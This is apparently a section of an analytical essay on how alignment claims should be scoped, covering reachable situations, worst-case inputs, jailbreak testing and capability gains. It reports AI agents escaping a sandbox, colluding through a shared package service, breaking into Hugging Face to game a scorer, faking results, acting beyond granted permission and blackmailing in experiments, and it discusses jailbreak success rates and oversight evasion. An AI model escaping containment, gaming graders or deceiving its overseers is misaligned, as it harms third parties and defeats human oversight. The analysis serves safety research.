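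Following instructions has to be a rule about each action, not a goal to maximise over time. A system that aimed to follow as many instructions as possible might resist shutdown today so that it could follow more tomorrow. Carlsmith wants a system that considers only whether its current action follows its instructions, just as an honest person refuses to tell a lie even if it would prevent five later ones.

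### Inputs a system meets and inputs it could meet

Carlsmith says the system must behave safely on any dangerous inputs it is "in fact exposed to", a narrower set than the inputs it could reach. Suppose two firms use the same agent with the same tools and rules, and the agent would misuse a password if it found one. Somebody leaves a password in a file at the first firm. On Carlsmith's wording, the agent is aligned at the second firm only because nobody happened to do the same there. If the claim covers reachable situations, the agent is misaligned at both firms, because a password could have turned up at either.

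An alignment claim could arguably be limited to the inputs a system actually receives, since good behaviour on those inputs prevents any harm the system would have done. The phrase "could reach" also has no natural limit. A colleague could leave a password in a file, or a burglar could break in and connect the agent to new tools. A claim that had to cover every such possibility would soon cover almost every possible input. A usable claim about reachable situations must therefore state which parts of the set-up it holds fixed.

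The narrower wording is hard to apply because nobody knows, when making the claim, which inputs the system will receive. A developer can only forecast them, which brings back the problems of the deployment distribution, or work out which inputs the set-up allows.

At a large enough scale, a claim about every situation the system will reach often covers the same situations as a claim about every situation it could reach. If each task independently has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a certain kind of input, the probability that at least one of 10 million tasks contains it is above 99.99%. The two claims differ when the chance applies once to the whole set-up instead of separately to each task. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a test environment has a hole in it. Either every run has the hole or none does, so running more tasks doesn't raise the 1%. In 99 cases out of 100, the agent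 never encounters the hole, and the narrower claim can be true whatever the agent would have done with it.

### What fixes the reachable set

Computer scientists find the states a program can reach by starting from its initial states and repeatedly adding every state that one more step could produce. The same procedure works for an AI system. Let R₀ be the set of situations in which people place the system. R₁ adds every situation that can follow from one in R₀ through a single action by the system, its users or anything else in its surroundings. R₂ adds every situation that can follow from one in R₁ in the same way, and so on. The reachable set contains every situation in any of these sets.

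For the coding agent, R₀ includes opening a project folder, R₁ includes reading the file with the password in it, and R₂ includes being logged in to the customer database. A test that samples starting tasks draws directly only from R₀ and covers later stages only when the agent happens to reach them. A trial of 10,000 tasks has only about a 5% chance of showing what the agent does inside the database.

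Counting every step the agent is able to take, and not only the steps it would take, gives a larger set of reachable situations, which engineers can estimate without trusting the model. The larger set also covers cases where a careless user logs the agent in to a database whose password the agent would never have tried to guess. To draw up the smaller set, the developer would already need to know how the agent behaves, which is what the claim is meant to establish.

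An agent's tools and permissions determine which steps it can take. An agent without network access can't log in to a remote database, even if it finds the password. Monitoring can also make a situation unreachable, but only if a person or an automatic control stops the agent before it gets there.

Other agents can enlarge the set of situations a system could reach. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a working password. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds a password, and if they all share a folder, every other agent can then use it. Testing the agents one at a time would miss this.

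The situations a system could reach also depend on its capability, because security that stops a weak model may not stop a strong one. Carlsmith notes that a superintelligent system with enough hacking ability might be dangerous to run behind most available cybersecurity. Such a system could reach situations that its developers believe they have blocked.

### The same weights in two installations

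An installation is a model together with its surrounding tools, permissions and safeguards. The coding agent can reach stray credentials only in an installation without the credential filter, so the same weights can be misaligned there and aligned in an installation that has the filter.

Restrictions work by removing some situations and changing what is worth doing in the rest. Carlsmith gives the example of an office worker who could embezzle money. The employer doesn't rely only on the worker's good character, since security makes success less likely and the law makes failure worse for the worker. For an AI system, Carlsmith considers four quantities: how much it values its best permitted option (S), how averse it is to a particular rogue route (I), how much it would mind a failed attempt (F), and how much it wants what a successful attempt would bring (A).

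A simple model, which isn't Carlsmith's own, shows how these might combine. If p is the chance of success, the system goes rogue when pA − (1 − p)F − I is greater than S. With A = 100, F = 50, I = 10 and S = 10, it goes rogue once p rises above about 47%. A safeguard that keeps p at 30% stops it without changing its motives. If developers instead train a stronger aversion, raising I to 60, it goes rogue only when p exceeds 80%.

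But the aversion has to cover every route to power. A system that strongly dislikes lying may still find a way to take power without lying, a problem that AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor". Restrictions help because they leave fewer routes for the system's motives to rule out.

If an alignment claim covers only the situations a system could reach, alignment becomes a property of the installation, which many people will find wrong. We wouldn't call a thief honest because a locked cell keeps him from stealing. Similarly, two models in identical sandboxes may both behave perfectly, although only one would attack a company if the sandbox were opened. Both would count as aligned under such a claim, so a customer who plans to add network access next year couldn't use it to choose between them.

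Carlsmith accepts that alignment depends on the installation. He writes that, like alignment in general, corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to accept correction) is "relative to a particular environment and capability level". He treats limiting a system's options and shaping its motives as two ways of preventing the same rogue behaviour. He doesn't expect restrictions to be enough, because developers will probably leave some rogue options open, and on those inputs safety depends on the system's motives.

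The objection also loses some of its force once a claim has to name the installation it covers. A developer who sells a model to 1,000 firms must cover every situation reachable at any of them. A developer who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can't name the installation, so the claim has to cover whatever anyone might build around them. The thief comparison does show that a claim of this kind is only as good as the developer's knowledge of the locks. In July 2026, two leading AI companies reported that they had been wrong about their own locks.

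### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that block such work for customers and relied on isolation instead. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. As far as OpenAI's designers knew, the agents could not reach other companies' systems.

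According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service to reach the internet and found login credentials that users of other services had accidentally exposed. They used the credentials to break into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also got into other outside environments, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access had "proved insufficient" because the agents could reach shared services that had routes to the outside.

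OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had turned the package service into a message board. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' messages and reasoning. Agents used the board to share tools, credentials and assignments, so hundreds of others could use a route that one agent had discovered, and about 700 joined the attack.

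Agents that couldn't solve their tasks honestly looked for ways to cheat, and that search led them to the board. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 make up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had earned their answers legitimately. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Anyone working out in advance where the agents might go would therefore have needed to allow for their false beliefs as well as their abilities.

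Monitoring didn't contain the agents. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and the staff on call traced it to agents using the package service as a message board and a way through the network. They decided the test could continue. The service crashed on 4 July, and over the next two days OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents found a new route the following day. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

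The incident shows why each kind of situation needs to be assessed separately. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, then no more than 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face. But of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the message board when the attack began, over 90% joined in. That figure probably overstates how often randomly chosen agents would join in under the same conditions, because most of these agents were on the board to look for ways to cheat. It is still many times higher than any plausible alignment claim could allow. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* includes the reasoning of one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

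The incident also bears on Carlsmith's four steps. The instructions told agents to use only a specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail, so the fourth step was largely in place. Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope but joined anyway. The first step had already gone wrong in training. OpenAI found that training had rewarded an agent for copying a piece of software it was supposed to recreate. Agents also probed off-limits infrastructure more often over one of the training runs that produced the main model in the incident. The same habit had grown from copying an answer to breaking into another company, which is some evidence on the question Carlsmith left open. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI reconstructed the link afterwards from training records and did not test it with a controlled experiment.

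Agents also faked actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed. The fakes they found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The investigators weren't asked to determine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. By Carlsmith's stricter definition, the whole incident took place on safe inputs, since OpenAI could still shut the models down and study what had gone wrong.

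OpenAI stresses that customers' installations are different. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the instructions and software that surround it in OpenAI's products. This is direct evidence that the same weights can behave very differently in different installations, although it comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments. It doesn't establish that the product is aligned in every situation it could reach. If the original rate were 5%, a hundredfold reduction would leave a rate of one in 2,000, and 30,000 agents in the same situation would still produce about 15 attacks.

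### Allowing for a failed safeguard

Anthropic disclosed the first of its own cases on 30 July 2026. A configuration error had already connected its models to the internet, so they didn't need to break out as OpenAI's agents had. The models attacked real companies, although the text they received described a simulation.

Anthropic itself called the models' conduct misalignment, though someone could argue that they acted reasonably on what they had been told. That defence is stronger the less evidence they saw that their targets were real.

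The configuration error put real companies among the inputs the models received, so the models fail even Carlsmith's narrower wording. If an engineer had fixed the error before the tests began, the models would have been just as disposed to attack but would not have had the chance, and the narrower claim would have been true. The wider claim would still have been false, provided it counted configuration errors as things that could happen.

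A claim limited to the situations that developers believe a system can reach will be wrong whenever they have overlooked a route, and more capable systems are better at finding such routes. For example, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on 20 July, the day before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, the company described a separate incident in which a pre-release model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

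One remedy is to widen the claim to cover every situation the system could reach if any one safeguard failed. A developer who relies on a sandbox would then also have to find out what the model would do outside it. This larger set of situations is harder to test, but it is still far smaller than the set of all possible inputs.

The margin works only if the safeguards are independent. If three independent barriers each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If they all depend on one service with a 1% chance of a flaw that would open all three, the risk is at least 10,000 times as high. OpenAI's plan after the incident follows this reasoning, with separate network controls for the sandbox and the wider cluster, so that a breach of one doesn't open the other.

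In OpenAI's case, the evidence needed for such a margin existed before the attack. Agents had gained administrator access to the package service on 26 June and used it for more than a week to run their own commands and trade credentials. OpenAI's logs from those days recorded what the agents did once that safeguard had failed.

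## Every possible input, including contrived and hostile ones

A claim about reachable situations fails if its makers have overlooked a way the system could reach some situation, as OpenAI's staff did. A claim about every possible input avoids this problem because the system meets every situation as input (here again the text it receives, not Carlsmith's whole environment). If it behaves well on every input, it behaves well in every situation, as long as its weights and the rest of the set-up stay the same.

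The set of all inputs has no natural weighting to average over, so the claim has to hold for each input separately. If p(x) is the chance that the system misbehaves on input x, then p(x) must be at most the tolerance t for every x.

### The case for the widest domain

A low average failure rate protects people only as long as nobody is looking for inputs that cause failures. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in all but one of every million wordings. A program that tries 1,000 wordings a minute will need about 17 hours, on average, to find one that works. An AI system trying to get a harmful plan past ten human reviewers could also search, going through many plans until it found one whose harm they would miss.

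Developers also can't list in advance the inputs their systems will receive. Cryptographers face a similar problem and deal with it by assuming that an eavesdropper reads every message. Most messages have no eavesdropper, but a cipher that is secure under that assumption protects everyone, and its designers don't need to know who is listening. Similarly, if a coding agent behaved well on every input, its developers wouldn't need to predict who next year's customers will be. The agent would leave stray credentials alone even if they became ten times as common.

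A single failure may also expose a flaw that matters elsewhere. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compare searching for such failures to testing a self-driving car in the worst situations engineers can devise, even if they don't believe anyone would try to cause a crash. A model that fails on an odd input can also fail on similar ordinary ones, as the rewordings of harmful requests by Angell and colleagues suggest. The failure can also be isolated, and philosophers who study dispositions disagree about whether one weak spot counts against an object's overall disposition.

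### A definition for some, a research target for others

Few people define alignment as covering every possible input. Gumbau Mezquita does, as a convention for his proofs. Carlini and colleagues distinguish alignment from alignment on worst-case inputs. They ask in their title whether "aligned" models stay aligned when a user constructs the worst input he can, which would make no sense as a question if the word already covered every input.

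The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the worst case to decide which research is worth doing. He thinks alignment research should aim to prevent a model's worst misbehaviour, which may be very rare and may occur mostly when the model expects nobody to notice. He compares this with computer security, which every engineer could in principle build in from the start, but which usually suffers unless some team makes it their main job. This view doesn't commit him to calling a model misaligned because of one bad input.

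Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research points out that people assume the worst for several different reasons and often mix them up. If someone is working against you, you should expect roughly the worst case, but that doesn't follow if the worry is only that training might happen to produce a bad system. For example, if half the systems that training could produce are bad and training doesn't favour either half, the chance of getting a bad one is 50%.

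Another reason is that the value of extra safety work depends on how likely success already is. Suppose the chance P of avoiding disaster rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as people do more safety work. The gain from a little extra work is then proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%. The same work achieves about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme, so someone who expects things to go well should prepare for a somewhat worse world than he expects, and a pessimist should prepare for a better one.

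People also assume the worst case because small risks add up. With 100 independent ways to fail, each with a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 39%.

The answer to the complaint that a scenario is far-fetched depends on the reason for covering it. If the reason is attackers, the answer is that an attacker will deliberately bring the scenario about. If the reason is that small risks add up, one can agree that each scenario is far-fetched and point to the total risk. If someone is choosing where to put their effort, the complaint may simply be right. The argument from attackers is the strongest of these, but it covers only inputs that an attacker could find and deliver, so it doesn't cover a string that nobody could ever get into the agent's files.

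### Describing inputs that nobody can produce

The obvious way to pursue the widest standard is adversarial training, in which a person or program searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. This doesn't work for inputs that the searcher can't produce. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit product of two unpublished primes. A model could behave perfectly until an input contained those primes, which it could check with one multiplication. No tester could write that input, but someone might publish the primes after the model's release.

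Evan Hubinger, working at OpenAI in 2019 with guidance from Christiano, developed a method that avoids this problem, called relaxed adversarial training. The searcher only has to describe a class of inputs, and "a text that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048" is an easy description to write. If α stands for such a class, the formula is

P(misconduct in deployment) ≈ the largest value, over all α, of P(α occurs) × P(misconduct given α)

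Misconduct here is narrower than poor performance. Hubinger counts an honest mistake as acceptable, and also a failure to do anything useful.

For any class, the product is the chance that an input belongs to the class and the system misbehaves on it. It can't exceed the overall chance of misconduct, and it equals that chance when the class contains every case of misconduct. So if the largest product is at most ε, the overall chance is also at most ε, provided one of the searcher's descriptions covers all the misconduct. Otherwise, the largest product can be lower than the overall chance. For example, if two unrelated kinds of misconduct each have a product of five in a million, the overall chance is ten in a million, but the largest product is only five in a million unless one description covers both.

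For the coding agent, the calculation looks like this:

| Class of tasks | Chance that a task belongs to it | Chance of misconduct in the class | Product, per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 99.99% | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| Tasks with stray credentials | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5 |
| Tasks where the agent notices that stray credentials work | 5 in a million | 100% | 5 |
| Tasks containing the nonsense string | 0 | 90% | 0 |
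| All tasks | 100% | 5.1 in a million | 5.1 |

The category "tasks with stray credentials" accounts for 98% of the total and shows the developer where the problem is, while "all tasks" gives the exact total without showing what to fix.

The nonsense string has a product of zero, so the formula leaves out inputs that never occur in deployment, even though it grew out of worst-case worries. In Christiano's earlier version, every permitted description counted, however unlikely, so he had to rule some out. Otherwise the searcher could answer "an input that would make the system want to kill everyone", and no training could remove that failure. Hubinger relies on the probability to exclude such answers. If an attacker slipped the nonsense string into one task in 100,000, its product would be nine in a million, higher than that of the credentials.

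Describing a class of inputs is most useful when the misconduct depends on something testers can't fake. Suppose the agent misused credentials only in files with a valid digital signature from one particular bank. Anyone can check the signature but only the bank can create it, so adversarial training would never trigger the misconduct. "A file signed by the bank" still describes the class, but someone must estimate what the agent would do with such a file without showing it one.

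Hubinger assigns this job to an overseer, roughly a person who can consult the model itself. The overseer estimates both probabilities, and training penalises the model by their product. The overseer can't settle the estimate with ordinary tests. If the overseer starts out thinking every failure rate equally likely and then sees n clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next m tasks is m/(m + n + 1). After 100,000 clean tests, that chance is 99% over the agent's 10 million monthly tasks. Only evidence from inside the model could lower it enough, so Hubinger concludes that the method depends on tools for reading what a network is computing.

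One objection is that a model trained against the overseer's verdict could learn to satisfy the overseer without behaving any better, making its misconduct harder to find. Hubinger replies that the verdict has to be reliable only until the model starts to deceive, because the training is supposed to prevent it from ever becoming deceptive. The early checks are therefore critical, since an overseer who misses the first deceptive version may be unable to trust any later verdict.

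### What the limits theorem proves

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, a developer cannot train misconduct down to the point where no input could bring it out. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some kind of behaviour, such as politeness. A model's score after a given prompt is the average score of the sentence it writes next.

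They then treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text. The ill-behaved source has weight α and the well-behaved one has weight 1 − α. The theorem assumes that:

- α is greater than zero.
- The ill-behaved source has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.
- The two sources never become alike. However much text has gone before, each further sentence from the ill-behaved source is, on average, evidence for that source over the other, worth more than β on a logarithmic scale.

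Given these assumptions, for any ε above zero, some prompt of at most about (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε.

The proof works like updating odds. Before any prompt, the odds on the ill-behaved source are α to 1 − α. Each sentence of a suitable prompt multiplies these odds by roughly e^β or more, so they grow exponentially with the prompt's length, and the length needed depends on α only through its logarithm.

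For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) could be between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, if log(1/α) is 18, the ill-behaved source has a weight of about one in 66 million and the formula gives 4.3 sentences. If log(1/α) is 30, the weight is about one in 10 trillion and the formula gives 6.7. The attacker therefore has to write about two more sentences when the ill-behaved source is 160,000 times rarer.

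Some common defences force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't make the attack impossible. If the developer puts fixed instructions before every conversation, the prompt length needed grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system writes n replies and shows only the best, the bound on prompt length rises by (log n)/β, which is 1.4 sentences for the best of 1,000 replies. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for the well-behaved source, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

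Wolf and colleagues' result assumes that a model contains a source that behaves badly after every prompt and stays distinct from the rest. This is a stronger condition than their summary suggests, which says the result covers any behaviour with a finite probability. A model that produces a harmful sentence once in a billion billion replies needn't contain such a source. Whether real models do is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues had no way to extract these sources, so they used separately trained models as stand-ins. With these stand-ins, a chat version of Llama 2 changed its behaviour after about as many sentences as the theory predicted.

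The theorem also applies only to models with fixed weights and no other restraints while they run. It doesn't cover a filter that blocks bad replies, or methods that adjust the model's internal activity as it writes. It concerns the next sentence, not what an agent does over several hours. It also doesn't apply if training removes a behaviour completely, so that α equals zero, though nobody could confirm that by sampling.

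Alignment training may even help the attacker. The estimated β was five times larger for the chat model than for the version without alignment training. From this, Wolf and colleagues conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to separate from good behaviour, which shortens the prompt an attacker needs.

### Attempts to break real models

In 2023, the failure of automated text attacks was poor evidence that ordinary training had made language models robust. Carlini and colleagues ran the best such attacks of the time on Vicuna, a small open model with alignment training, and the attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time. To check whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, they used exhaustive search on another small model, GPT-2, to collect cases in which they knew that some input would produce a chosen output. The better attack found such an input in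 only 11% of these cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as much text. On models that also accept images, their own attack succeeded every time. They conjectured that better text attacks would do the same to models that accept only text.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful requests in a field, such as hacking. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*, GPT-5 went through about 5,000 hours of attempted attacks before its release in August 2025, but at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day. Their results included a recipe for a petrol bomb, which is less alarming than the claim sounds. A month later, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reported that a United States government team had got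 past the protections of ChatGPT Agent about half the time, by combining weaknesses in the surrounding software with an attack on the model.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the nonprofit FAR.AI, is the most systematic comparison so far. It tested 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed by experts on each of four leading models, in five fields that included chemical weapons and hacking. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the costs of finding a universal attack by random search.

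| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

Grok's failure rate was about 6% on randomly chosen attacks and 77% on attacks that experts chose. The weights were the same in both cases, so such a rate depends on who chooses the inputs as much as on the model.

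The zeros show a real difference between developers, but they don't show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist every input. The earlier rule for clean tests puts the attack success rate at no more than 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations of their techniques, so up to 300,000 could work if the random attacks were representative. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they consider powerful, and they say that passing their test doesn't make a model secure.

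Testers with more time and access do break such models. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and the institute couldn't verify the final version, so FAR.AI may have tested stronger safeguards than the ones the institute broke.

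OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says the company spent over 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips searching for universal jailbreaks, and that it continues to search after release. Callahan's *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* reports that the institute still found some. The security company Penligent, summarising the system card, says the institute found them in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours, though with much more access than an ordinary user has. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports the institute's wider view that safeguards are improving but every system it had tested could be bypassed.

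A successful attacker also gets a capable tool, as the title of *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) indicates. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, at a typical cost of $168. That test measured the ability that safeguards now have to hold back, not the model's resistance to attack.

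An attacker who can download a model can strip its safety measures instead of searching for an input that gets past them. In The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), the London group Tech against Terrorism says that people can do this to leading models within three days. All 13 stripped models it tested failed. A claim about how the original weights respond to every input doesn't cover the altered weights the attacker is running.

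### A standard that nobody meets

If every model fails when skilled people attack it for long enough, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both fail the widest standard, even though one costs at least 240 times as much to break as the other. People fail it too. Some combination of lies, threats, drugs and lost sleep would get almost any bank clerk to open the vault, but we don't call clerks dishonest because of that.

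Hostile inputs are a bigger problem for models than for people, partly because an attacker can practice on a model. He can start thousands of conversations, each with no memory of the others. A robber can't rehearse this way on a bank clerk, who remembers the last attempt and may call the police, and even a successful trick may work on only one bank, once. An input that gets past a model's safeguards will usually work on every copy with the same safeguards, and anyone who learns of it can use it.

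A better reply is to state how hard it is to make the model fail. Safe makers rate a safe by how many minutes it holds out against someone with good tools, rather than promising that nobody can open it. A developer could similarly claim that a model behaves well on every input that a search of a stated kind and budget can find. That claim can be true of one model and false of another, and an outsider can check it. It doesn't cover every possible input, because it leaves out those that are too expensive to find. The developer also has to specify what the attacker can see, because GPT-5.6 Sol held out against FAR.AI's search but not against government testers with special access. Meeting the claim protects the public only as well as the weakest comparable model does, because an attacker who fails against GPT-5.6 Sol can spend $58 on Grok.

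### Agents that act well on false evidence

The set of all possible inputs includes lies that the agent has no way to detect. Suppose a thief steals the account of the coding agent's manager and uses it to tell the agent to log in to a customer database and delete old records, which the customers still need. The message is in the manager's usual style and includes a valid approval code. If the agent deletes the records, it does serious harm, but a careful employee would have done the same.

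If the manager had sent the thief's message, the agent would have received the same text, so no training could make it obey the manager and refuse the thief. Requiring it never to do harm on any input means requiring it to refuse the manager as well. A claim about inputs can therefore only be about whether the agent acted rightly given what the input contained.

This defence doesn't excuse an agent that believes whatever it reads. Tech against Terrorism put 627 requests useful for planning an attack to 134 models. The models gave a usable answer just under 2% of the time when the user claimed to be a terrorist, and 16.9% of the time when the user claimed to be a safety researcher. A terrorist can easily claim to be a researcher, and a sensible one will. If terrorists are as likely as researchers to make that claim, it carries no information and shouldn't change the answer.

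The defence is even weaker when the agent has already recognised the deception. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking software outside the scope of its task. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes took this as approval even when its reasoning had noted that the reply was probably automated. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, and it cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

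The right act also depends on the stakes. If an agent is 99% sure that it has permission to delete a database, and a mistaken deletion would cost $1 million, then going ahead has an expected loss of $10,000. Waiting ten minutes for someone to confirm through another channel is nearly always cheaper. So an agent can be wrong to act even when its input makes permission very likely, if it could easily have checked.

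This way of judging makes the widest standard fairer but harder to apply. Anyone can see that the records are gone, but reasonable people may disagree about whether the agent had good enough reason to delete them. The same difficulty arises in contrived scenarios, such as the experiments in which models blackmailed a fictional executive, because the models may not have believed what they read.

### A model that refuses everything

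By this standard, a model that answers every input with "I can't help with that" seems perfectly aligned, as does a computer that is switched off, because neither ever uses a stolen password or explains how to make a weapon.

The usual reply is that people want more from a system than alignment. Hubinger counts doing nothing as acceptable, but he is looking for a way to train a system that never does anything unacceptable and also performs as well as its rivals. That requires one claim that the system is useful on average across the deployment distribution, and another that it avoids misconduct on every input. This also answers the complaint from machine learning that no system can perform well on every input, because a system can make many mistakes without ever sabotaging its owner.

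The two claims conflict in practice because real safety researchers ask some of the same questions as terrorists who pretend to be researchers. A model that rightly ignores a user's stated purpose has to refuse both or answer both, so someone has to decide how many honest users to turn away to stop one dishonest user.

Refusal can also do harm. Suppose an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, and stopping now would leave the doctors unable to read either copy. The set of all possible inputs includes one where the agent's history already contains the first half of the move, and a model that refuses everything would stop there. That model passes a test on every possible input only if the standard of misconduct ignores harm done by stopping.

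## The system after a gain in capability

Developers usually give a model new tools, more time to think and better information, and every few months they train a replacement. Even if a model behaved well on every possible input, its owner would learn little about the replacement, because a claim about inputs applies only to one fixed set of weights. Some researchers therefore call a system aligned only if it would stay aligned with more knowledge, options or power than it has now.

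The hypothetical coding agent, for example, leaves stray credentials alone 95% of the time, but only because it doesn't recognize what they are. By this standard, those cases don't count in its favor.

### The omnipotence test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put this view in its most demanding form. His omnipotence test asks what would happen if an AI system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the result would be terrible, he thinks the designers have written a program that in some sense wants to hurt them and lacks only the knowledge and power to do so, and that they should write a different one. He would treat any destructive behaviour they can predict under unlimited power as a bug, even if they never expect the system to have such power.

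He compares this to NASA finding that a rocket's engines would explode if four planets lined up. Even if no such alignment were due for a century, the engineers would conclude that the software handles some general case wrongly. They would fix the software, since the same mistake might show up in another way.

The test also removes the need to guess a system's limits. If a system is safe only because it can't discover some fact or reach some option, its safety depends on such a guess, and these guesses get harder as systems get more capable. A plan in which programmers watch for sudden gains and press a pause button works only if no gain comes faster than they can react. Yudkowsky would have the system itself detect a gain that nobody has vetted, and pause until someone approves its use. He also prefers a system that takes only approved kinds of action to one that avoids a list of forbidden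 actions, because gaining many new options doesn't expand what the first system may do.

Outside safeguards are his second line of defence. Designers should first build a system that doesn't want unapproved contact with the outside world, and then put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals in case they failed. They shouldn't count on the cage when they judge the system. Under a claim about reachable situations, by contrast, a secure cage can make the difference between an aligned installation and a misaligned one. His view also means that a search for a way past a safeguard is already a failure, even if it finds nothing.

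### Milder and more exact versions

Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, separates three ways in which a plan for safe AI can depend on a system's level of ability:

- **Scaling up.** The plan may work only while the system is weak. Suppose designers add restrictions so that the easiest way to do a task has a side effect they want. A more capable system finds a way to do the task without the side effect.
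- **Scaling down.** The plan may work only if the system is strong. A system that acts on its predictions of what people would approve of does badly if the predictions are poor, and the errors multiply when it stacks many predictions on each other.
- **Relative scale.** The plan may need two parts to be about equally strong. If one part proposes plans and another looks for flaws in them, improving only the proposer lets it find plans that exploit the checker's blind spots.

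The last of these requires no unusual capability, since a company can upgrade an agent and keep last year's monitor. In the earlier model of when a system goes rogue, an upgrade that raised the chance of success from 30% to 50% would make the agent with the weaker aversion go rogue, even though its preferences had not changed.

Garrabrant expects capability to rise quickly, so he worries about plans that would fail when it does. But robustness to such a rise is hard to achieve, and he acknowledges that people may have to rely on less robust systems and avoid pushing them too far.

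In an online discussion of Christiano's definition of alignment, Wei Dai suggested calling an AI system X% aligned if, given unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible in the universe. Christiano objected that this describes a system nobody will ever run. A system that scored well by this measure could still make disastrous mistakes about people when running on the computing power it actually has. He suggested calling a system that scores well "asymptotically aligned" and keeping "aligned" for actual behaviour.

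Dai's grade and Yudkowsky's test can also give different results. A system that seized control of the world and then ran it superbly would score close to 100% on Dai's scale. If a system received unlimited power and stopped to ask what to do, it would pass Yudkowsky's test, but its grade on Dai's scale would depend on what people told it. Christiano noted in the same exchange that a system effectively pursuing his long-term values would probably take power away from him in the short term. Such a system would be aligned in his terms but unwilling to accept correction.

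### Four kinds of gain

"More capable" can mean several things, and they don't all change the same part of an alignment claim.

| Kind of gain | Example for the coding agent | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| More knowledge | A file lists what each password opens | The input |
| More options | Its owner gives it administrator rights | The tools and permissions |
| Longer reflection | It gets an hour to think about a task instead of a minute | The computing allowed for each task |
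| Further training | The developer trains it on a million more tasks | The weights |

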